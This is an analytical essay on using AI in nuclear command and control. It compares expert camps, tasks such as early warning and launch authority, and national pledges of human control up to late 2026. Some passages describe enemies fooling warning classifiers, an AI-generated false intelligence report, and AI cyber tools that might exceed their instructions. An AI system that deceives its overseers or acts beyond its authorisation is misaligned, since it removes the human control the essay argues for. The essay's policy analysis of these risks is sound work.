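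Scharre fears that warning software would work in peacetime, earn the officers' trust and then fail in a crisis. He went too far in saying that AI can't adapt to new situations, since current models often do. His argument about testing holds up better. Self-driving cars improved by driving on real roads, with some accidents, but nobody can test a warning system on real nuclear attacks. Evangelists could still accept software that gives leaders more time to check a warning, as the laureates who met in Chicago wanted.

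Planning takes place before a war, when people may have weeks to check the results. Lin's example is finding the best route for a cruise missile. Mineiro would also use AI for war games and for comparing mixes of weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that AI might even let the United States manage with fewer nuclear weapons. Planners who are unsure where a launcher is may reserve two or three warheads for it, but they might need none if a conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it.

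Lin thinks AI is better suited to finding the best answer to a measurable problem than to recommending what to do. Planners can easily check whether a route avoids known radars, but not whether a forecast that an enemy will surrender is right. Planning software could therefore give precise answers that rest on a bad assumption about the enemy. Evangelists would add that such precision can make a nuclear war seem manageable.

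Decision-support software would be used during the crisis itself. New Paradigms Forum argues that it should be compared with a president who has only a few minutes, not one with days and many experts. A program could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths for several options, which might lead to a better decision than the president would reach alone.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to predict an enemy's reactions as well. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines using a model of Chinese leaders' decision-making to forecast China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear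 strike on the base in Guam and 2 per cent of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input, and humans would make the decisions.

Those figures add up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. A president might go ahead at 12 per cent and hold back at 30, but there is no record of similar attacks on China to show which figure is right. Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people, but nobody can yet test whether they do in a nuclear crisis. The models in the simulated crises often changed their advice when researchers repeated a question, so a single forecast could be especially misleading.

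Mineiro is more cautious than Peters. She said AI should not generate the response to an attack and becomes less appropriate as the counterstrike gets closer. Scharre thinks a recommendation that leaders don't know whether to trust could add confusion instead of giving them more time. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of options that leave out creative solutions. His concern is close to the evangelists' argument that a fixed program could not have found the settlement of 1962.

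### Orders, launch and retaliation

After the president decides, the order has to reach the crews through links that an enemy may be jamming or bombing. AI could choose the best surviving route. The worst failures would be delivering an order that nobody gave or losing one that cancelled an attack. Ordinary cryptography can already authenticate messages, so using AI for that step would add risk for little benefit. Using AI only to choose the route would be safer, because the crews could still authenticate the message when it arrived. All three camps could probably accept this, as long as a person gave the order.

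In a more ambitious version that Vaddi describes, the president approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit their targets without further approval. One human decision might lead to hundreds of decisions by machines. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system has this autonomy today. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because their military advantage is too small to justify them.

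Few people want a machine to hold launch authority. General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force says in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that a human, the president, will always make the decision. But McGuire applies this rule only to the first use of nuclear weapons. He expects leaders to delegate later decisions, and thinks AI might make some of them.

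Mineiro's exception rules out automated release without a human on the loop. Taken literally, that would still permit a machine that fires unless somebody stops it. She probably didn't intend this, because she also said that AI should never replace human judgement, but a law that copied her wording could allow it.

To retaliate after a decapitation strike, a machine would detect that the leaders were dead, then either launch or pass the authority to someone else. It could mistake a broken connection for a dead government. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018), a RAND Corporation study, argues that an overwhelming automatic response is the best deterrent to a surprise attack but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when forces are moving and accidents are more likely. By this reasoning, Perimeter's operators seem to have had it the wrong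 way round, since they were supposed to leave the system off in peacetime and switch it on in a crisis. This was less dangerous because Perimeter also had to detect nuclear explosions before it could act.

The table places Mineiro, McGuire, Vaddi and Peters with the warriors and Scharre and Lin with the Cassandras, though the fit is rough. Entries without a name are inferences from a camp's general position.

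| Task | Evangelists | Cassandras | Warriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Yes, unless they refuse all military work | Yes (Lin) | Yes (Shanahan) |
| Cyber defence | Yes, to prevent tampering | Yes for alerts, wary of automatic disconnection | Yes |
| Intelligence and tracking | No, if it threatens retaliatory forces (Arms Control Association) | Yes for identifying launchers, no for predicting attacks (Scharre) | Yes (Vaddi) |
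| Early warning | Yes, if leaders gain time to check | No, if it feeds the launch decision (Scharre) | Yes (Mineiro, McGuire) |
| Planning | Uneasy | Yes, where people can check the result (Lin) | Yes (Mineiro, Vaddi) |
| Decision support | Wary of ready-made options (Kimball) | No (Scharre) | Yes for forecasts (Peters), no for generating a response (Mineiro) |
| Transmission of orders | Yes, if a person gave the order | Yes for routing, no for authentication | Yes |
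| Launch authority | Never | No | Mostly no (Mineiro), with McGuire's exception after first use |
| Retaliation after decapitation | Never | No | Divided: yes (Lowther and McGiffin), no (Shanahan) |

### Finding an enemy's hidden weapons

A treaty banning automated launch would leave two serious disputes unsettled. One concerns AI that finds the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting. An attacker has to locate each launcher and hit it before it drives away.

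Suppose a launcher travels at 30 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after the attacker last saw it, it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After three minutes the area is about 7 square kilometres. AI can help by processing images faster, but the missile still takes time to arrive. Geist and Lohn report that an attacker would need three warheads of 475 kilotons, or five of 100 kilotons, to cover one launcher from ten minutes away. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it with one or two warheads, and conventional weapons might be enough at very short range.

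Destroying nearly all the launchers is not enough. If each of 100 launchers independently had a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, an average of five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6 per cent. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might combine sonar with sensors that detect a steel hull's magnetic field and satellites that look for faint wakes. The defender could respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for part of the Cold War, but never well enough to remove the threat of retaliation.

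This makes a successful disarming attack look unlikely. An attacker needs to be almost certain of success, but even a modest chance of it may make the country being tracked panic. Geist and Lohn argue that a nearly effective capability could be more dangerous than one that already works. They describe how Russia, worried about its mobile missiles, reinvested in large silo-based missiles, which it may have to launch during an attack. AI that finds launchers could therefore make such a country want faster launch procedures. An agreement to keep humans in charge of launches would not remove that pressure.

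Warriors can argue that finding enemy missiles protects their own cities, and Vaddi notes that threatening an adversary's nuclear forces is already part of American strategy. The US government also wants its own forces to be impossible to disarm. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, Colby (2026) insists on secure second-strike forces and calls modernising the nuclear deterrent the military's most important initiative. American warriors could thus favour tracking other countries' missiles while regarding China's ability to do the same as a grave threat.

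Lin's objection to agreements on AI, that an inspector can't easily tell what a computer is doing, applies here. Geist and Lohn suggest that, because an attack on mobile launchers needs weapons based close to them, countries could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Satellites can see missile batteries, so compliance would be easier to check. This would do less to protect submarines, but it seems more practical than asking a country not to analyse its own photographs.

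### Systems that serve both kinds of war

The other dispute concerns entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same satellites, sensors or communication links. An attack or a mistake in a conventional war can then affect nuclear decisions. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the enemy also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may think that a nuclear attack is coming. This AI has no connection to nuclear command, so a ban on automated nuclear launch would not cover it.

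Shanahan fears that errors will spread unnoticed from one system to the next. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other military systems feed into them. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a convoy of trucks for mobile launchers. A language model summarises this as "launchers leaving their bases", an analyst puts the summary in a briefing, and the president hears that the enemy is preparing to fire. AI has then helped to cause a false alarm even though no one gave it a role in nuclear command.

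Shanahan returned to the subject in September 2026. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), he mainly argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe, more than from AI having direct authority over weapons. He worries about automation bias and about "epistemic capture", which he finds more insidious. The phrase seems to describe leaders whose whole picture of events comes from machines, which would leave them with no independent way to notice an error.

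Shanahan also separates NC2, the exercise of command by people, from NC3, the equipment and procedures they use. A government could keep AI out of the president's conference and still let it select most of what the president hears there. At the CSIS debate, the moderator asked whether it would always be possible to trace who was responsible for a faulty input, and Mineiro said no. That makes her position that a human must answer for the decision harder to apply, since the president may be accountable for a mistake that nobody can trace.

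Shanahan acknowledges that some of this danger existed before AI, since people have always passed on bad intelligence. His remedies are fairly modest. He wants military leaders to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would help an officer who has an hour to ask questions much more than one who has 13 minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that several American agencies develop a standard method for assessing risk together.

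Vaddi's circling conventional weapons might let the United States reserve fewer nuclear warheads, which arms controllers would normally welcome. But Geist and Lohn point out that a threat to use conventional weapons against nuclear forces is more believable than a nuclear threat, and could frighten the target into launching its missiles before it lost them. Warriors can claim the reduction as a benefit, but evangelists who count only warheads would miss this danger.

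### Adding a classifier to a warning system

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose an old warning system sounds an alarm when two satellites and a radar all report a launch. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Engineers add a neural network that examines satellite data and produces a score within seconds. On its own, the network would detect 95 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the two systems miss attacks independently.

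If the network can cancel the old system's alarms, and cancels nine in ten of the false ones, a false alarm will occur on only one day in 100,000. But the combined system will detect about 94 per cent of attacks, missing six times as many as before. If the network can sound the alarm by itself, the combined system will detect 99.95 per cent of attacks but give a false alarm about every two and a half years. A third design shows the network's score to an officer and leaves the old alarm unchanged.

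Mineiro wants to give the president more time, which suggests letting the network sound the alarm, since it does not have to wait for the radar. The president would still decide. Lowther and McGiffin would go further and use the network's result to select a response. A warrior who worried mainly about accidental war might prefer to let the network cancel alarms.

Scharre might accept a program that recognised missile launches in peacetime, since tests and space launches provide real data. His objection that information might look different in a crisis would still apply, because jamming or a conventional war could change what the satellites saw. Showing the score to an officer passes more of Lin's tests than the other designs do, because the old system keeps working if the network fails. It does not lower the stakes or give the officer more time, and it may add another number for the officer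 to doubt.

For evangelists, the network's value depends largely on the country's launch policy. It could give officials time to call the other government, but in a country prepared to launch within minutes, it could bring them closer to a launch decision that evangelists don't want anyone to make.

An enemy could also try to fool software that can cancel alarms. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker who believes it has found a pattern of launches that the software will classify as harmless. Even if the attacker is wrong, its belief could start a war.

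All three camps could probably accept a trial in which the network runs beside the old system and its scores reach only engineers. But even a few years without a false alarm would not show that the network's false-alarm rate was as low as the old system's, or that it would recognise a real attack.

### How well the labels fit people

Geist and Lohn of RAND sorted experts differently after three workshops in 2017, where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed what might happen by 2040. "Complacents" thought the hardest nuclear tasks would remain too difficult for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might do some of them but should have no part in nuclear war. "Subversionists" concentrated on how an enemy could trick the software.

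RAND sorts views mainly by what they expect AI to be able to do and how it might go wrong, while Buchanan and Imbrie sort them mainly by what they think AI is for. Alarmists resemble Cassandras, but they also worry about AI that finds submarines too well, a concern that has little to do with fragility. A subversionist may be a Cassandra who fears that an enemy will fool American warning software, or a warrior who hopes to fool the enemy's. RAND has no category for evangelists, and Buchanan and Imbrie have none for complacents.

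AI's progress since 2017 makes the complacents' technical argument look weaker, although hiding a submarine is still easier than finding one. In AI Frontiers, Peter Singer is similarly calm about launch decisions, but because he thinks leaders are too self-confident to hand them over to AI. Geist and Lohn suspect that their workshops had too few complacents, because the engineers who came cared more about safety than most. They also noticed, though only anecdotally, that younger participants found it easier to imagine trusting an AI adviser. If that holds, some of the disagreement may fade as younger people take charge, even if their trust in the software is unjustified.

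Shanahan is the clearest example of someone whose views span the camps. In 2019, when he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, he told an audience they would find no stronger proponent of military AI, but that he paused at nuclear command and control. Asked about an American Dead Hand, he said, "No. We do not." Breaking Defense also reports that he disliked the term "arms control" for AI and preferred international norms. Seven years later, he gave his warning about AI and nuclear operations at an Arms Control Association event.

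Shanahan's reasons come from different camps. In 2019 he cited the immaturity of the technology, as a Cassandra would, and called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision", which is closer to the evangelists. Marcus reprints his statement that no language model "in its current form" belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. That wording could allow a better model. For nuclear launch, however, his 2025 article rules out even a better model, because he thinks machines cannot replicate human moral judgement.

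Others fit their labels almost as badly. Peters, who wants AI to forecast China's reaction to American strikes, quotes Shanahan's warnings with approval and says humans should never cede the choice of targets. Mineiro argued for more AI but said nuclear command is the one area where she would never choose to accept risk. Scharre argued against her in their debate, then endorsed using AI to track mobile launchers, which Shanahan considers especially destabilising. At the end, the moderator said Mineiro and Scharre agreed more than they had at the start.

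The labels also give little information about which country a person is trying to protect. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that the effect of AI depends on what each government means by deterrence. Russian doctrine treats "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military pressure. Her argument is conceptual and does not show how Russia uses AI. Suppose a Russian program recommends a nuclear alert as ordinary pressure, and an American program classifies the alert as preparation for an attack. Warriors in both countries would have the decision support they asked for, and each program could make the crisis worse while working as its designers intended.

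## What governments have promised about human control

All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. But most of the promises concern only the decision to use them. If a Russian program recommended a nuclear alert and an American program misread it, a war could start without either government breaking its promises about AI. Nearly all the promises are also statements of policy that a government can withdraw on its own.

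### The American, British and French pledges

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, recommended that nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, proposed a similar pledge at the White House a few months later. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials thought the idea was weird and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He suggested that the pledge got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, because those officials had bigger problems.

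The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi calls this a first among the five recognised nuclear powers, but Britain published a similar promise earlier. In June 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, it promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used. In August, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement" in a paper for that year's NPT review conference, which also referred to actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions.

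"Informing" is the most demanding word in these pledges because, taken seriously, it requires people to take part in the steps by which a president learns of an attack, as well as in the order to respond. But nobody has specified what those people must do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop describes an operator who selects and authorises specific targets, which gives little guidance to an officer watching software classify a flash that might be an attack.

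Congress wrote part of the pledge into law in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The section declares it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Unlike a posture review, which a president can rewrite, the statute can be repealed only by Congress. But the word "should" makes it more a statement of policy than a prohibition, and the clause on human action covers carrying out the president's decision, not the warning that led to it. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would conflict with the clause because the software would authorise the response without further human action. Their manual mode would comply because it shows the president a prepared option.

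The Trump administration renewed the pledge in May 2026, in its national report to the NPT review conference, promising to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" in all cases. The renewal was useful because the administration had released no nuclear posture review of its own in 2025 (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). The new wording is a little looser than the 2022 text, which required a human for all critical actions. One human somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 text, though the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence.

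American efforts to spread the pledge have had mixed results. In February 2023 the State Department proposed a political declaration on military AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported at the time that a clause on human control of nuclear weapons was central to it. The version that governments can now endorse has no such clause. The allied wording returned in the 2024 "Blueprint for Action" from REAIM, a separate series of conferences. Sixty-three countries endorsed the blueprint, including Pakistan but not China or India.

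### China, Russia and the other nuclear states

The American arms control official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia for a similar promise before China made one, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think this sentence echoes the allied paper of 2022, but it is much shorter and leaves out both "informing" and "executing". Vaddi, who worked on the issue at the White House, would not call it an agreement. But he counts it as a win, by the standards of American arms diplomacy with China, that the two governments published the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

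A year later China published a white paper on arms control with broader wording, under which people must take ultimate responsibility and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". Saalman notes that China had used similar language at the United Nations in 2021, so this was a return to an older position. The wording could cover more than the 2024 sentence because it is not limited to one decision, or less because China alone decides which weapons are relevant.

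Russia accepts human control in principle but objects to most attempts to specify it. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, saying that international law does not define them clearly. The objection is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Russia, which would rather not discuss Perimeter. In May 2026, Russia told the NPT conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons".

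The table gives the most recent relevant position of each nuclear-armed state.

| Country | Public position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop in all cases (May 2026) | Informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| Britain | Human political control (June 2022) and joint allied pledge (August 2022) | Informing and carrying out the decision |
| France | Joint allied pledge (August 2022), cited again in 2026 | Informing and carrying out the decision |
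| China | Human control of "relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) | Unspecified weapons, while the 2024 sentence covers the decision to use nuclear ones |
| Russia | "Decisive" human involvement and judgment (May 2026) | Nuclear weapons in general, under the top leadership |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | The decision |
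| Israel | No public pledge | |
| North Korea | No public pledge | |

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so its silence on human control is unsurprising. North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

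### The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that command systems that use AI will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not binding, but it asks for more than the Lima sentence because it covers the command system as well as the decision and calls on governments to show how they will apply the principle. In remarks published by the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball describes the informal exchanges on military AI under another 2025 resolution as inconclusive.

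The 2026 NPT review conference, like the two before it, ended without a consensus document that might have turned the separate pledges into a common one. Kimball reports that the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations or even hold urgent discussions. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue". The United States wanted to talk about China's nuclear build-up and offered multilateral talks that Kimball considers too vague to lead anywhere. The American and Russian reports to the conference contain the newest wording on human control, but they are separate national statements.

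### The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi

Xi visited the White House in late September 2026, and the two governments used different names for AI when they announced the results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, with the next exchange by November, and a new channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, has the same two items but calls the technology AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name.

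The difference over human control matters more. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks (2026) finds that the Chinese account includes this sentence, while the American one includes the dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese account presents the sentence as Xi's own remark, whereas in 2024 both governments reported that their leaders had affirmed human control. Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that before the September meeting Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's 2026 remark covers AI in general and does not single out nuclear weapons, so it adds little to the Lima sentence.

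In a follow-up in November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that the United States and China had taken the first step by establishing the dialogue. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They were still setting up the channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

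Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had proposed working together to keep AI under human control. If Bessent described the conversation accurately, the understanding covers more than nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and a human can be "involved" without being in control, for example by switching on a system that then acts automatically.

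On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating Ronald Reagan's words from 1984. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) covers four points, none of which concerns AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. By early December, the most specific public result of the autumn's diplomacy on military AI was therefore one American official's account of a conversation.

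On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement published by his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposed compact is closer to the evangelists' hopes for AI as a whole than to a rule about launch authority. It would help in a nuclear crisis mainly if the duty to disclose incidents covered military systems, which governments tend to exempt from civilian rules.

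### Why the promise settles little

Suppose two governments had signed the Lima sentence as a treaty and meant to keep it. A warning might then pass through these steps.

1. Software classifies satellite readings as an attack. The sentence does not apply, because nobody is yet deciding to use a weapon.
2. A language model summarises the evidence and another program drafts three responses. The sentence still does not apply. The word "informing" in the American pledge would, but an officer who glanced at the summary might be enough to satisfy it.
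3. The president picks one of the responses. The sentence applies here, and the president has kept to it by choosing.
4. The order goes to the crews. Section 1638 calls for human action at this step in the United States, but the Lima sentence does not mention it.

Governments want AI most in the first two steps. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) found that all five recognised nuclear powers endorse human oversight and see value in AI for spotting threats and supporting decisions. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. A leader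 could have acted on that report without breaking any promise about human control.

The promise also leaves control undefined. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that governments lack a shared understanding of "human control", "meaningful human control" and both phrases about the loop. A government could mean any of these things:

- a leader switched the system on, or approved its instructions beforehand;
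- a person can stop the system before it fires;
- a person gives each order to fire;
- a person gives the order after having the time, the independent information and the authority to refuse.

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode passes the first test but fails the third. Perimeter passes the third if officers sat in the bunker, but it may not pass the fourth. Cassandras need something like the fourth, because they object that the person will believe the machine. Many evangelists require at least the third, since somebody has to answer for the order. A warrior who wants speed could settle for the first and still truthfully describe the system as under human control.

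Saalman points out that the United States promises human *control* over nuclear decisions but only human *judgement* over the use of force with conventional weapons. A bomber that can carry both kinds of weapon may therefore operate under both standards, and an enemy watching it approach would not know which one applied.

Even an agreed definition would not show whether people were exercising control. An officer who has approved every recommendation for five years may have excellent software, or may have stopped checking. Exercises could help to show which. Suppose that instructors insert 20 false alarms into an officer's drills without warning. An officer who judges independently might catch 90 per cent of them, or 18 on average. One who accepts the machine's answer without checking half the time would catch 9 on average. If the pass mark were 15, the first officer would pass about 99 times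 in 100 and the second fewer than once in 100. This would measure control far better than an organisation chart does, but only if officers could not tell which alarms were drills, and it would not work for a president who never attends the exercises.

A government could run such tests on its own officers, but its rivals would have trouble checking the results. Kimball estimates that Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and that China has about 550, counting silos that are still empty. Satellites can count launchers well enough to police a freeze, but they cannot show whether a program in a bunker advises an officer or gives the order, which may depend on a single setting. Inspectors who saw the code would not know whether the same code ran in wartime, and neither side would willingly show a rival the software its survival depended on. Schwartz and Horowitz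 found that a state has difficulty proving its automated threats are real. For the same reason, it cannot prove that it has no automated launch system.

The promise still provides some restraint. The automated threat in the survey of British MPs works only if the enemy hears about it, and a government that announced it would break its public pledge. This would do the most harm to the reputations of the United States, Britain and France, because their pledges are the most detailed. A secret system meant to reassure a government's own leaders would not harm its reputation unless somebody exposed it. The pledges therefore restrain automated brinkmanship better than they restrain a hidden Dead Hand.

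### Proposals to make the promise concrete

In September 2026 two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals, which The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Cassandras would gain most from this, especially if the definition set a minimum time for the decision. If the minimum were five minutes, a leader with 13 minutes could meet it, but a leader with only two minutes to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine could not. That country would have to give up launching on warning in such cases. Many evangelists would welcome that, and warriors who fear decapitation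 would refuse it. Russia would presumably object to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself.

The same experts propose limits on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. They worry that a program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, leaving the victim minutes to guess whether the rival government ordered the attack. Neither proposal forbids attacks that a person orders, so warriors could probably accept both. Cassandras would get protection from one kind of accident. Evangelists would prefer to forbid all such attacks, since blinding a nuclear rival is just as frightening when a human orders it. The victim of a forbidden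 attack would also have trouble proving that no human had approved it.

Hotlines are easier to agree on, because they restrict nobody's weapons. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries created centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Jiang wants a dedicated military line for AI incidents. Washington and Beijing have had less success communicating in a crisis. Chinese officials declined American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak before the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

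The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would carry notices that something had gone wrong. In an illustration with invented numbers, a government finds an intruder in its command network and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Its rival would send a notice claiming an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents, but also after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, to gain time. A notice should then raise the estimated chance of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent, and silence should lower it to about 12 per cent. The channel would therefore be informative even if governments sometimes lied, but a slow notice would make an attack seem more likely. If a Chinese officer needed days to get permission to write, an accident could look more like an attack than it would have without the channel. The two governments would do well to agree on a short holding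 message that junior officers could send on their own authority.

All three camps can support hotlines and notices. Cassandras get a second source of evidence about an alarm, evangelists get a person to talk to, and warriors give up nothing. War on the Rocks compares these measures to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and stresses that they come without verification or enforcement. States can also drop them easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Saalman suggests starting with the specific tasks AI performs in each country's forces, because technical journals and industry reports reveal more about those than official doctrine does.

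Kimball wants nuclear states to go further and commit to human control through coordinated action or, better, a binding agreement. He also calls for them to build technical "firebreaks" into their command systems. Algorithms that help with early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems, and no AI would choose nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war. The states would report regularly to a group of government experts on their use of AI.

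Physical separation partly answers Lin's objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can verify limits on AI, because an inspector can check that no cable connects two systems more easily than search for hidden code. But the inspector would need access to some of the world's most secret facilities. The officer who reads the screen would also still connect the two systems, and automation bias could lead that officer to pass on an error. Cassandras would want the drills as well.

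A treaty against automated launch would keep the final order with humans, as evangelists want, and most Cassandras would support it. Warriors would disagree about it. Lowther and McGiffin would have to give up the automatic mode they propose, while McGuire could accept a ban that covered only the first use of nuclear weapons, since he expects leaders to delegate later decisions. North Korea would have to rewrite its nuclear law. The United States also seems unlikely to agree for now, because Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

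Kimball also demands that nuclear states abandon plans for prompt retaliation and declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. This demand does not mention software, but it addresses the worst case more directly than a definition of human control would. A president who does not plan to launch before the incoming warheads land has time to question a computer's warning, call the other government and wait for data from a second sensor. Evangelists and Cassandras can both support the demand without agreeing about AI. Warriors who trust their submarines to survive an attack might accept it too, but those who expect to lose their silos or their leaders in the first half-hour would see it as giving up the weapons they most need to protect.
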